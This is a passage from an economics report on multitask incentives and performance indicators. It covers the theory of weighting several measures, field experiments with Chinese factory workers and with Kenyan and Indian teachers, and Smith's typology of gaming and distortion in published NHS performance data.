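Gibbons retells a business case of this kind. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if their earnings rose from the year before. They kept earnings rising steadily by changing the timing of shipments to customers and paying in advance for services, both at some cost to the firm.

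### Why the weights have to be set together

The test and the essay mark above respond to different activities, so the best weight on one doesn't depend on the other. Real indicators usually overlap. If the essay's markers also count spelling, and nobody can coach for the essay, then m₂ = (1, 1, 0). With a weight of 1 on each indicator, the district pays for spelling twice. The teacher puts two units into drills and one into writing, and the surplus is 0.5, the same as with the test alone. The best weights are 1 on the essay and 0 on the test, even though the test was the district's best indicator before the essay was added.

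An indicator that is useless alone can also make another one more valuable. Suppose the district can detect memorized passages, which gives it a measure of coaching, m₃ = (0, 0, 0, 1). The district has no reason to reward coaching, but if it deducts 2 for each unit detected, coaching no longer brings a net reward. It can then safely raise the weight on the coachable essay mark from 1/5 to 1. The gain from the essay mark rises from 0.1 to 0.5, as if coaching could not raise the mark.

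Noise complicates the choice. Feltham and Xie extended the analysis in 1994 to measures that contain errors, and Budde restates their formula for the best rate on a single measure as

α = (b·m)/(m·m + rσ²)

With several noisy measures, the principal must choose weights so that the total rewards roughly the right mix of work without exposing the agent to too much risk. In *Balancing Performance Measures*, Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001) find that when the agent has several tasks, a measure that becomes more sensitive to the agent's work shouldn't always get more weight, even if it matches the firm's goals perfectly. It should get more weight when the agent has only one task.

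A principal with enough informative measures can remove distortion completely. *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* proves this, but adds that removing all distortion is best only if the same combination of measures also gives the most precise evaluation. Otherwise the principal should accept some distortion in return for less risk. A scheme can therefore use too many indicators even if all of them are relevant and none is manipulated.

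### When tasks affect each other

The arrows are less reliable when doing one task makes another easier or harder. In Budde's example, only the first of two tasks has value, and doing either makes the other easier for the agent. One measure tracks only the valuable task, while a broader one responds equally to both and has twice the error variance. The broad measure's angle implies that it should achieve only half of the possible surplus, but without risk it achieves three-quarters, because an agent who does one task will do some of the other anyway. She also responds more strongly to the broad measure, so the principal can get the same useful work while exposing her to less risk. If she is sufficiently risk-averse, the principal does better with the broad measure, even though it is distorted. Budde concludes that a principal should judge a measure by the efforts it leads to.

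The opposite case, in which the tasks are perfect substitutes, is more worrying. Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof of their result about the builder's fixed wage covers two activities, but the argument also works with more.

Suppose a teacher will work 36 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them among drills, writing and debate. Each task has diminishing returns, and its benefit is the square root of the hours she spends on it. The district can ask her to spend 12 hours on each, for a total benefit of 3√12, or about 10.4.

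If the district rewards only drills, she spends all 36 hours on them and the benefit falls to 6. Adding an equal reward for writing raises it to about 8.5, with 18 hours on each task. The second indicator helps, but the district was still better off with no rewards. The rewards might persuade her to work longer, but she would need to work 54 hours a week to restore the original benefit, and the district would have to compensate her for the extra 18. If debate were as essential as the builder's care, no number of extra hours on drills and writing would be enough.

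As with the builder's speed and care, a reward for debate would solve the problem only if all the rates were equal. If the district needs a low rate for debate because the rating is noisy, it has to lower the rates for the test and the essay as well. (Hiding the weights from her is another possibility, with costs of its own.)

### Do more measures always divert effort?

Economists often describe diversion as the automatic result of rewarding some tasks and not others. Prendergast (1999), reviewing the research on incentives, writes that paying for any subset of tasks will move activity towards those tasks and away from the rest. One could easily infer that every new indicator takes effort from whatever remains unmeasured.

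As with two tasks, this is true only when the tasks compete for the agent's time or energy and she would otherwise do some of the unmeasured work unpaid. The coachable essay example meets neither condition, so the essay mark takes no effort away from debate.

Diversion can also accompany an improvement. Suppose that the three tasks are partial substitutes and that the teacher enjoys a certain amount of each, with a cost of

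C = ½(t₁² + t₂² + t₃²) + ½(t₁t₂ + t₁t₃ + t₂t₃) − (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

Each task is again worth 1 per unit, there is no noise, and the district pays the best rate on whatever it measures.

| Tasks measured | Best rate | Drills | Writing | Debate | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| Drills | 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Drills and writing | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.50 |
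| All three | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

When the district adds a measure of writing, debate falls from 0.33 to zero, as critics of such schemes would predict. But writing triples, and the surplus rises. Looking at only debate or only writing would therefore misjudge how much the new indicator helped. The third indicator then restores debate without reducing drills or writing, because total effort rises.

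So adding measures does not always divert more effort. A decline in an unmeasured task does not by itself prove that a scheme did harm overall, because the net effect depends on how much the lost work was worth and how much the measured work really improved.

### The conditions for harm

A principal who is free to give a new indicator no weight loses nothing by having it except the cost of collecting it. Harm comes from the weight the indicator ends up carrying, including any unofficial weight it gains when managers start judging people by it.

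In the separable model one can work out how much weight is too much. If the new indicator doesn't overlap with the old ones and its errors are unrelated to theirs, rewarding it at a rate α changes the surplus by

α(b·m) − ½α²(m·m + rσ²)

The gain is zero at twice the best weight, and any larger weight does harm. For the clean essay mark the best weight is 1, so a district could set it at almost 2 and still gain something. For the coachable mark the limit is 2/5, far below equal weighting with the test.

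Noise narrows the margin in the same way. Suppose nobody can coach for the essay but the marking is erratic, with rσ² = 4. The best weight is still 1/5, with a gain of 0.1, and a weight of 1 still loses 1.5. The district couldn't tell from these figures alone whether its problem was coaching or noise, but it would need to know because the remedies differ. Averaging the marks of several essays for each pupil would reduce the noise but wouldn't help with coaching, since pupils could memorize material for all of them.

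There may be no safe weight for a measure if an essential task is still unmeasured and competes with the measured tasks for the agent's attention. The homeowner's reward for speed did harm at any positive rate, and rewarding a second measurable part of the builder's job would not have helped while his care remained unmeasured.

A principal who can't measure the essential task might instead look for an agent who already cares about it. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) studies companies that want both profits, which are easy to measure, and social impact, which is harder to measure. It shows that investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than they do. They can then give her stronger incentives for profit without distorting how she divides the company's resources. By the same reasoning, a school district that hired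 teachers who love debate could offer a larger bonus for test scores without drawing too much of their effort away from debate.

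## Do people in controlled studies neglect what is not measured?

The prediction that a bonus for one task can draw effort away from others is hard to test, because researchers have to measure the neglected work, and workers who know this may stop neglecting it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) solved this problem in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* by secretly hiring inspectors.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

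The experiment covered 126 workers at five clock and electronics makers in China's coastal Fujian province between 2009 and 2012. They did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices or fitting components into clock modules. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the products and kept no record of who had made each one, so careless workers ran almost no risk. The hired inspectors checked every product, in a separate room or after hours, and recorded who had made it.

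Each session lasted about three days. After a baseline round, the researchers picked half of the workers at random and offered them a bonus for every product above an hourly target. The target averaged 24 percent above normal output, and the bonus averaged about 40 percent of base pay. The other half received a letter encouraging them to work hard. The two groups then swapped.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent. Defects were rare, so the absolute increase was small. On average, workers made 1.2 percent of the possible mistakes in the encouragement round and 1.6 percent in the bonus round. The 72.4 percent comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which magnifies small changes near zero, and about a quarter of the hourly records showed no defects. But Hong and colleagues report that using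 the plain defect rate leads to the same conclusion.

The result depended heavily on how workers were ordinarily paid. In the three factories that paid a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0 percent and the defect rate by 97.0 percent. In the other two, which already paid by the piece, it raised output by only 3.7 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. The journal version of the study, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), likewise finds a significant trade-off only among workers on a flat wage.

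Piece rates may still harm quality. Workers who were already paid for speed had probably sped up as much as they wanted to and accepted any loss of care, so a small extra incentive had little effort left to divert. The comparison is also between different factories doing different jobs, since nobody randomly assigned workers to flat wages or piece rates. Hong and colleagues think this matters little, because each factory had chosen its form of pay to suit its main products and the experiment used only minor supporting jobs.

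The encouraging letter raised output by 21.1 percent among the flat-wage workers. Across all the factories, after allowing for differences between workers, it brought no significant rise in defects. So workers had room to speed up without spoiling the goods, but the bonus pushed them past that point and quality fell.

### Unrewarded work that someone can see

Many other workplace studies have found no loss of quality, and in several of them the employer could see the quality. In an earlier experiment by Hossain and List (2012), at one of the same Chinese factories, managers could observe quality, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. The company in Lazear's (2000) study of windscreen installers had a similar safeguard, because workers on piece rates had to replace any defective windscreen at their own cost.

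An experiment with academic referees compared more and less visible parts of the same job. As Hong and colleagues describe Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014), the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees for submitting their reports before a deadline, and the reports came in much faster. The quality of the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, didn't change, but their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

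This suggests that concern for one's reputation can partly substitute for a reward. Hong and colleagues recommend that principals who cannot pay for every part of a job at least observe the unrewarded parts, and perhaps publicize the results. An agent that knows about a held-out measure and expects someone to check it may keep up the work it covers, so the measure may provide little evidence about work that nobody watches.

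Quality can even improve under piece rates. Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, tried to reconcile the mixed evidence with the standard prediction that workers paid for quantity will neglect quality. In their experiments, workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage. One possible reason, suggested by the title, is that workers who don't know how closely their employer checks may take a piece rate as a sign that they are being monitored, and so take more care. This effect would fade if they learned that nobody was checking. Workers may also do better work to return a favour. Hossain and Li (2014) found that a high piece rate led people to do better work even though quality did not affect their pay. Hong and colleagues caution that some studies of this kind used temporary or irregular workers, which makes the results harder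 to apply to regular jobs.

The results of observational studies are also mixed. Hong and colleagues cite several that give the theory some support, including Lu's 2012 study of American nursing homes, but describe the effects in earlier tests as generally small.

### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) followed 100 primary schools in western Kenya. A Dutch charity ran a prize scheme for teachers in 50 of them, selected at random, in 1998 and 1999. Teachers won suits, tea sets or bed linen, worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary, if their school did especially well or improved most on the district's exams. The scheme gave pupils who missed an exam a very low score, so that schools would not gain by keeping weak pupils away.

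By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. (In a bell-shaped distribution, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.) About two-thirds of this lead came from persuading more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exams. Even a pupil who guessed every answer on the multiple-choice papers could expect about 25 points, while an absent pupil was counted as scoring 15. The dropout rate, which the charity had hoped to reduce, did not change. Among pupils who sat the exams, scores rose by 0.14 standard deviations, but the evidence for that gain was statistically weak.

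The charity also gave exams of its own that did not count toward the prizes. On these, the estimated effect in the second year was −0.02, which is close to zero. Most of the questions asked pupils to fill in a blank, while the district's exams were nearly all multiple-choice. Pupils in the prize schools did relatively better on the few hard multiple-choice questions on the charity's English test. This fits with teachers' advice in extra preparation sessions never to leave a multiple-choice question blank.

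Headmasters in the prize schools reported more of these sessions. But teachers' attendance did not improve, although teachers in the region missed about a fifth of school days. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but pupils reported no increase.

Most of this looks more like gaming than effort diversion. The teachers found easy ways to raise their scores under the formula. Glewwe and colleagues saw no sign that other learning had suffered, but they could easily have missed a modest loss. The margin of error on the charity's exams is roughly −0.14 to +0.11 standard deviations, so a loss as large as the gain on the district's exams is just barely compatible with the data.

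The advantage on the prize formula disappeared in the year after the scheme ended, which is unsurprising because teachers no longer had a reason to get reluctant pupils to take the exam. The difference in exam scores also shrank, but so many pupils had left the sample that Glewwe and colleagues couldn't tell whether those who remained had kept what they had learned.

### Bonuses for Indian teachers

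A larger trial in India had a much better result. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government-run village schools in Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, teachers earned bonuses based on their school's results in mathematics and language. In another 100, each teacher's bonus depended on her own pupils' results, and the last 100 had no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3 percent of annual salary.

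The scheme rewarded improvement by pupils at every level. Paying for the number of passes would have invited a threshold effect, where teachers concentrate on pupils just short of the pass mark because they gain little by helping anyone else. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite several studies, including Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), on the risk of perverse results from test-based incentives. In their trial, pupils at every starting level gained at least 0.1 standard deviations on average.

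After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, for which nobody received a bonus. In the rewarded subjects, the gains were about as large on new questions as on repeated ones, and as large on conceptual questions as on mechanical ones, which suggests that they did not come from drilling on old papers.

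Muralidharan and Sundararaman traced the gains in the unrewarded subjects, science and social studies, to the gains in mathematics and language. After they controlled for each pupil's improvement in those two rewarded subjects, the bonus schools had no further advantage in science or social studies. Their teachers had apparently done nothing special for the unrewarded subjects, but the pupils' better reading and arithmetic presumably helped them to learn other things.

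This is a somewhat different kind of complementarity from the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where doing one task makes another easier for the agent. Here the rewarded work raised results in the unrewarded subjects. A teacher could have spent less time on science and still seen her pupils' science scores go up. There is a faint hint of this in the second-year data, where science scores in the bonus schools were about 0.05 standard deviations lower than the pupils' mathematics and language results would predict. That difference is weak evidence on its own, but it shows why better scores in an unrewarded subject do not rule out that teachers diverted effort from it.

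Idle time also affects whether people neglect what is not measured. A national survey had found that on any given day a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent and fewer than half of all teachers were teaching. The bonuses did not improve attendance, but the teachers who turned up taught more.

A little arithmetic shows how new effort can make up for diverted effort. Suppose that an hour of good teaching adds f₁ to children's learning and an hour of exam drilling adds the smaller amount f₂. If a bonus moves s hours from teaching to drilling and brings forth n new hours of drilling, children learn more overall when

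n·f₂ > s·(f₁ − f₂)

If good teaching is worth twice as much as drilling, the bonus must add more than one new hour for each hour it diverts. If good teaching is worth only a fifth more than drilling, one new hour makes up for five diverted ones. Muralidharan and Sundararaman think India may be close to the second case, because exam preparation is so central to schooling there that good teaching and test preparation may not differ much.

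### High-stakes tests in the United States

American evidence comes mostly from accountability policies rather than experiments. Glewwe and colleagues summarize Jacob's 2005 study of a Chicago policy that held back low-scoring pupils and put their schools on probation. Scores rose, especially in the skills tested by the high-stakes exam, and some schools raised their scores by moving more pupils into special education. In Kentucky, Koretz (2002) estimated that rewarding teachers raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test tied to the rewards, but by much less on another test.

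Gaps like these are good evidence that the rewarded score exaggerates what pupils have learned, but they don't show that pupils learned less of anything. If scores rise by 0.5 on one test and 0.1 on another, both have risen. To find out whether teachers are neglecting debate, a district needs to check whether pupils have become worse at it.

Some responses involved no teaching. Figlio and Winicki (2005) found that school districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on high-stakes test days. Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that 4 to 5 percent of elementary teachers in Chicago helped pupils cheat, and that cheating became more common after the city introduced high-stakes testing.

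Muralidharan and Sundararaman report that randomized trials of teachers' bonuses in New York and Tennessee found no effect on learning. These trials therefore provide little evidence about whether bonuses divert effort from unmeasured work, since there is no sign that the bonuses changed the rewarded work.

### Why the studies disagree

The trials in China, Kenya and India differ in how the tasks were related, how much slack the workers had and how long the incentive lasted.

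| Setting | Effect on rewarded work | Effect on unrewarded work | Relation between the tasks | Spare capacity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, flat wage | Output +29.0% | Defect rate +97.0% | Substitutes | Considerable | About 3 days |
| China, piece rate | Output +3.7% | No significant change | Probably substitutes | Little | About 3 days |
| Kenya | District exams +0.14 SD | Charity's exams −0.02 SD | No clear sign of either | Considerable | 2 years |
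| India | Mathematics +0.27 SD, language +0.17 SD | Science +0.11 SD, social studies +0.18 SD | Complements in pupils' learning | Considerable | 2 years |

The relation between the tasks seems to explain more than spare capacity does. The flat-wage workers in China, the Kenyan teachers and the Indian teachers all had spare capacity, but the unrewarded results got worse in China, stayed about the same in Kenya and improved in India. Spare capacity lets people do more rewarded work without taking time from other tasks, but they may still neglect quality if that pays better, as the Chinese workers did by working faster and less carefully.

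It is harder to explain why India did so much better than Kenya. Kenya's prizes depended on a whole school's results, so a teacher who worked harder shared the benefit with her colleagues. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a weak, shared incentive may encourage only easy tricks, while a strong individual one might make real teaching worthwhile. The Indian trial offers some support, since after two years the individual bonuses had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and the school-wide ones by 0.15. But even the school-wide bonuses worked better than Kenya's prizes, so differences in teachers' training or in the tests may also matter.

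A study's length could bias its result in either direction. The Chinese workers probably saw the bonus as a one-off chance and had little reason to worry that a run of defects would bring stricter inspections later. Over several months they might have been more careful or found better shortcuts. In Kenya the response grew with experience. Some teachers realized only at the first prize ceremony that pupils who missed the exam had hurt their chances of winning. The effect on the prize formula score rose from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, so a one-year trial would have missed much of the gaming.

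### How large is the diversion?

These studies don't support a single typical figure, but they suggest that large losses are unusual. The clearest loss was in the Chinese factories, where each 1 percent of extra output went with a rise of about 1.9 percent in the defect rate. This did not cancel the gain, because defects were rare. If we assume for simplicity that each product could have only one defect, the pooled figures imply that a group of workers who made 100 products with 1.2 defects under the encouraging letter would make about 116 with 1.9 defects under the bonus. Hong and colleagues found that the bonus raised output even after subtracting the defects, but they did not examine whether the extra output was worth the cost of the bonus.

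A maker of wall clocks might accept two-thirds of a defect in exchange for 16 more clocks, but a maker of smoke alarms might not, and would also need to know how serious the defects were. In the school trials, the average effect on the unrewarded tests ranged from roughly zero to a gain about two-thirds as large as the gain in the rewarded subjects. But those tests covered academic subjects, the part of a school's unrewarded work most likely to benefit from better reading and arithmetic. Opponents of teachers' bonuses had feared that pupils would become less curious or worse at arguing a point aloud, and neither trial tested for this.

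## What kinds of harmful response do published indicators provoke?

From the 1980s, British governments published more and more figures on the performance of public services. According to Smith (1995), they expected gains in efficiency and fairness and gave less thought to the costs. *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* lists eight harmful responses to publication, though Smith did not oppose it. The factory and school experiments tested mainly for neglected work, but Smith's list also includes mistakes by the people who read the figures.

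### The eight responses

Tunnel vision, another name for effort diversion, is concentration on what the indicators cover to the exclusion of important work that they leave out. Goddard and Smith (2001), in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*, give the example of targets for prescribing generic (unbranded) drugs. Doctors and managers preoccupied with these targets may put off other changes to prescribing that are just as worthwhile.

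Suboptimization is the pursuit of narrow local objectives in ways that harm the organization as a whole. Smith described managers of local benefit offices who resisted new technology because retraining staff would make it harder to meet their targets for settling claims quickly. Each office's figures would have reflected the delays from retraining but not the technology's benefits to the wider organization.

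Myopia is focusing on short-term issues when the long-term results may not show up in the indicators for years. For example, a drug that helps patients stop smoking counts against a family doctor's budget now, while the better health and the savings elsewhere come later.

Measure fixation means pursuing success as measured rather than as intended. NHS emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within five minutes, and some hospitals employed a "hello nurse" who only made contact with each patient within that time. This is gaming in the sense used so far. The indicator was meant to represent prompt care, but contact was much easier to provide.

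Misrepresentation covers both creative reporting and fraud. Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998), in *The NHS Performance Framework*, describe hospitals under pressure to report a low rate of D&Cs, a minor operation on the womb. The official returns included only the first procedure coded for each patient, so staff could keep a D&C out of the count by entering it second. People are tempted to misrepresent their performance when they supply the data used to judge them.

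Misinterpretation means drawing the wrong conclusion from accurate figures. It happens because many influences on a result lie outside the organization's control. *To Publish or Not?* (Mason and Street, 2004) reports that in 1990/1 Pontefract General Infirmary had 95.5 percent more deaths in general surgery than its patients' age, sex and diagnoses would predict, the worst figure in England. The cause could have been poor surgery, or patients who were sicker than others with the same diagnosis.

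Gaming, in Smith's narrow sense, means changing one's behaviour for strategic advantage, usually by holding back now to get an easier target later. The NHS judged hospitals on an "efficiency index" that required gains every year. One medical director told the York researchers that his hospital had done well at first and saw little scope for repeating it, so it planned to let its ranking fall and earn credit for improving later. Soviet factory managers had the same reason to hold back, because a good year brought a harder target.

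Ossification is paralysis caused by rigid measurement. If a hospital's gynaecology department is judged by its share of day cases, it has a reason to avoid newer techniques that treat the same women as outpatients, because the indicator rewards what was good practice when it was designed.

Smith traced the eight responses to four causes. Ossification comes from an inability to adapt to new circumstances. Misinterpretation and gaming arise because the people in charge cannot interpret the data properly. Gaming arises this way because a government that can't work out what a hospital ought to achieve tends to judge it by what it achieved last year, which gives the hospital a reason to hold back.

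The remaining five responses come from goals that diverge from the measures, or from an inability to measure complex work. These two causes are hard to separate in practice. For example, managers at the benefit offices would have had much less reason to resist the new technology if the offices' figures had measured its value.

Other writers have used different classifications. Bouckaert and Balk listed 13 "diseases" of public productivity measurement in 1991, and Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood later based a shorter list on English health targets.

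### What the York researchers found in hospitals

In the 1998 York study, Goddard and her colleagues looked for five of the eight responses in eight NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Officials in each of two regions nominated four hospitals whose performance varied widely. The researchers conducted 41 interviews with chief executives, medical directors, nurse managers, junior doctors and officials outside the hospitals.

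Most of the evidence of tunnel vision came from waiting-time targets. One senior official spent most of the working week chasing individual patients who were about to exceed the limit. Some hospitals cut their numbers cheaply by treating every cataract patient on the list, and left people who needed more expensive operations to wait. Others put patients on a "pending list", where they waited to be added to the waiting list.

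The evidence on misrepresentation was mixed. A finance director at a health authority, which bought care from hospitals, admitted colluding with the local trust over its efficiency figures. Some hospitals had a reason to make their waiting times look worse, because extra money went to those that missed the targets. But other interviewees said they could have distorted their figures and chose not to, out of honesty or fear of detection. Many junior doctors didn't know what the indicators were.

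Respondents worried less about myopia than the theory might suggest. Most felt pressure to meet short-term targets, but they also thought their superiors would accept a poor year in return for a better long-term result. Goddard and colleagues attribute some of this tolerance to the informal information that officials used alongside the indicators.

Interviews like these can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is or how much it harms patients. The admissions of collusion and invented figures are fairly convincing, since the speakers had nothing to gain by making them up. Other studies found similar responses. Smith's 1993 study of maternity services found that managers concentrated on deaths around the time of birth at the expense of other aspects of care. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) cites a 1997 survey of 104 British primary head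 teachers, whose answers to open-ended questions covered every item on Smith's list except ossification.

York researchers returned to hospitals after the government introduced star ratings in 2001. According to the University of York's *York research reveals problems with NHS star ratings* (2005), staff at one highly rated hospital admitted manipulating data to improve its grade. Hospitals' ploys included reclassifying trolleys as beds and timing cancellations so that they would not count. Researchers also heard reports of managers bullying staff to meet targets. Some hospitals nevertheless welcomed the ratings, which had aligned local management with national priorities and exposed bad senior managers.

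Russell Mannion, who led that research, now counts 20 or more harmful consequences. One that is not on Smith's list is a vicious circle in recruitment, where a low rating deters the staff a struggling hospital needs. But in *What a performance*, Mannion also credits the ratings, helped by extra funding, with shortening waiting times.

### What a further indicator does to each response

Sorting Smith's list by the effect of adding an indicator is this report's analysis, not his. It is based on the mechanisms he describes and, where relevant, on the York evidence.

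A new indicator should help most with tunnel vision, provided that it covers neglected work. Goddard and Smith suggest using many measures for this reason, though they note the cost of collecting them. The improvement may be only partial. In the three-task example, a new reward for writing tripled the amount of writing but eliminated debate, which was still unmeasured.

Measure fixation should also decline if no single trick satisfies both indicators. A hospital gains much less from a hello nurse if it must report how long patients wait for a doctor as well as for first contact. It might still send a doctor for a hurried first look, so the designers would also have to anticipate tricks like that.

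Whether adding an indicator reduces myopia depends on what the indicator measures. Smith recommends measuring some of the processes that lead to long-term results, such as vaccination rates rather than the incidence of disease. A doctor who vaccinates more children this year then gets credit this year. Adding another measure of this year's spending would make the short term more important.

Whether a new indicator worsens suboptimization depends on whose performance it covers. Patients who are fit to leave hospital sometimes stay because health and social services disagree about who is responsible for them. Another target for the hospital alone could make that dispute worse, while a joint target for reducing delayed departures would give both services a reason to settle it. Smith warns, however, that when a team shares a target, each member can leave the work to the others.

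Adding indicators probably does little to change gaming in the narrow sense, where managers hold back performance to keep later targets low. Smith advises using a range of indicators, since it is harder to hold back on several at once while keeping them in balance. Smith also advises leaving managers somewhat unsure which one will count. But the NHS already had a range in 1998, and managers gamed the efficiency index because it mattered most and sometimes affected senior staff's rewards. A new indicator helps if it reduces the weight on the old one. If its targets also rise with each year's results, managers have another indicator to hold back on.

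Adding indicators does little to stop misrepresentation. A hospital that codes D&Cs as secondary procedures can keep doing so after the government adds a patient survey. An independent source to check the hospital's figures against would help, but it would be serving as an audit. More paperwork may even make the data worse. A medical director who had to classify complaints one way for the health authority and another way for the NHS Executive suggested that his staff save five hours and "make the figures up".

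Misinterpretation is likely to get worse as indicators are added, because each has its own outside influences to allow for. Chance also produces more false alarms. Suppose each indicator has a 5 percent chance of flagging an ordinary hospital as unusually bad. With 20 independent indicators, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

Combining the indicators into one score does not remove the difficulty. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy, in *Unintended Behavioural Consequences of Publishing Performance Data*, quote a finding by Jacobs, Goddard and Smith that subtle changes to the weights can move some hospitals almost half the length of a league table. Readers may also overlook the indicators that matter. The government published English hospital death rates every year from 1992 to 1996 among a large set of indicators, and Mason and Street report that the death rates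 received virtually no publicity. Even the health secretary at the time did not know they existed.

The informativeness principle assumes a principal who can make the best use of every signal, which a newspaper reader or a busy minister would struggle to do. But some added measures make the others easier to interpret, such as a record of how ill patients were on arrival.

Adding indicators also tends to make ossification worse, because each one brings another definition that somebody must revise when practice changes. Replacing the measure of day cases with one that counts outpatient treatment would help the gynaecologists, but adding the new measure while keeping the old one might leave them with two conflicting targets.

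### Smith's remedies and their drawbacks

Smith proposed ten remedies, and thought that four of them would help in most situations:

- involve staff at all levels in designing and running the scheme;
- use the indicators flexibly, without relying on them alone for control;
- try to quantify every objective, however elusive;
- keep the scheme under constant review.

Front-line staff can often see how a target will go wrong, and they record data more carefully if they think the measure is worthwhile. Using indicators flexibly means treating a bad figure as a reason to investigate. In Goddard and Smith's example, unusually long hospital stays might result from late ward rounds, which leave no time to arrange transport home the same day. A manager who only punished the ward for its figure might never learn this.

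Smith thought it was desirable to measure every objective, even crudely, if the indicators were going to be a central instrument of control. The alternative was to make them less important and rely, as the NHS had for many years, on values shared with the staff, which he called "clan" control. Constant review also has a drawback, because frequent changes disrupt data collection and make it hard to follow performance over time.

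Three more remedies suit services whose objectives are vague: measuring clients' satisfaction, seeking expert interpretation and auditing the data. The remaining three each address a single problem, and Smith concedes that they can aggravate others. Encouraging managers to think about long careers should reduce myopia, but a manager who expects to stay for years has more to gain from holding back, since she will benefit from the easier targets later. Benchmarks based on other organizations remove the reward for holding back, but only if the government can find comparable organizations.

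Keeping the number of indicators small is meant to prevent misinterpretation, but it conflicts with quantifying every objective. Goddard and Smith scored both remedies against a version of the list with a ninth response, complacency, which is the lack of ambition that comes from doing no worse than others. In their scoring, a small set of indicators has one beneficial effect and four harmful ones, while quantifying every objective has six beneficial effects and one harmful one. The scores are the judgement of two experienced researchers and weight every effect equally, however serious it is.

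### Can broad measurement feed the problem?

Smith advises measuring more where the indicators leave gaps, but van Thiel and Leeuw see extensive measurement as a danger in itself. They argue that the growth of auditing since the 1980s has raised the cost of monitoring, and that the resulting "measure pressure" can produce tunnel vision, suboptimization and ossification. The more a government monitors, the better its agents learn which parts of their work it cares about, and they may eventually direct all their efforts at satisfying the monitors.

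The possible result is what they call the performance paradox, a weak correlation between indicators and performance itself. They take the idea from Meyer and Gupta, who described four processes that wear indicators out:

- Positive learning: everyone improves so much that the indicator no longer separates good performers from bad.
- Perverse learning: people discover what is measured and use that knowledge to manipulate their results.
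- Selection: better performers replace poor ones, so the remaining differences are small.
- Suppression: people ignore differences in performance.

Positive learning and selection are signs of success, so a weak correlation does not prove cheating. Suppose that an indicator equals a hospital's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 across hospitals, the correlation between quality and the indicator is √(4/5), or 0.89. If the worst hospitals then improve until the standard deviation of quality is 0.5, the correlation falls to √(0.25/1.25), or 0.45. The indicator is as accurate as before, and no hospital has become worse.

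An indicator can also make performance look worse than it is. The share of crimes that the Dutch police solved was falling while they were arresting more offenders and the courts were punishing more of them. The indicator did not account for crime becoming more violent or for the police more often arresting groups of people for a single crime. A British waiting-list target made performance look better than it was. Patients were to wait no more than two years for an operation, but the count began at their first hospital consultation, so hospitals postponed the consultations.

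Van Thiel and Leeuw's case against broad measurement is weaker than it looks, because they also blame the paradox on having too few indicators. Following Meyer and Gupta, they recommend multiple uncorrelated indicators that change over time. They object mainly to pressure, which can be high or low however many measures there are. A hospital might record 40 figures that managers use only to decide what to investigate, or it might have a single figure on which the chief executive's job depends.

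Smith's condition about control supports the same conclusion. He wants every objective quantified when the indicators carry a lot of weight, and is willing to rely on shared values when they don't. The remaining disagreement is whether officials who collect many figures can resist attaching rewards to them. A health authority finance director in the York study already thought there were too many indicators for anyone to do well on all of them, and expected people to waste time trying to discover which was the "real" one.

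## What happened when governments managed services by many targets?

The Soviet Union set targets for its state enterprises for some 60 years, adding and changing indicators as managers learned to exploit the old ones. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) draws on the work of Alec Nove and Joseph Berliner, economists who studied Soviet industry, to describe three problems that persisted.

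- The ratchet effect was gaming in Smith's narrow sense. In Nove's words, a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".
- Threshold effects included letting performance slip at enterprises that were well ahead of their targets.
- Output distortion was effort diversion, which harmed the quality of the goods in particular.

Planners could not easily solve the first two problems together. Basing each enterprise's target on its own past results gives the good ones a reason to hold back, while setting one target for all gives the good ones no reason to exceed it. Adding indicators doesn't remove this dilemma. Planners also could not rely on the officials who supervised the enterprises, because those officials cared about the same indicators as the managers did and so tolerated or even encouraged gaming.

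### England's star ratings

From 2001, the English government published an annual rating for each NHS trust, based on about 50 kinds of targets. It divided the targets into a small set of key targets and a wider "balanced scorecard", then combined them into one score. Ratings ran from zero to three stars, and the last set came out in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). By then the system covered about 600 organizations, including hospitals, ambulance services and family-doctor groups.

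Under the system, which critics called "targets and terror", managers whose trusts did badly on the key targets could lose their jobs. Those whose trusts did well got more freedom from central control and could keep certain surpluses.

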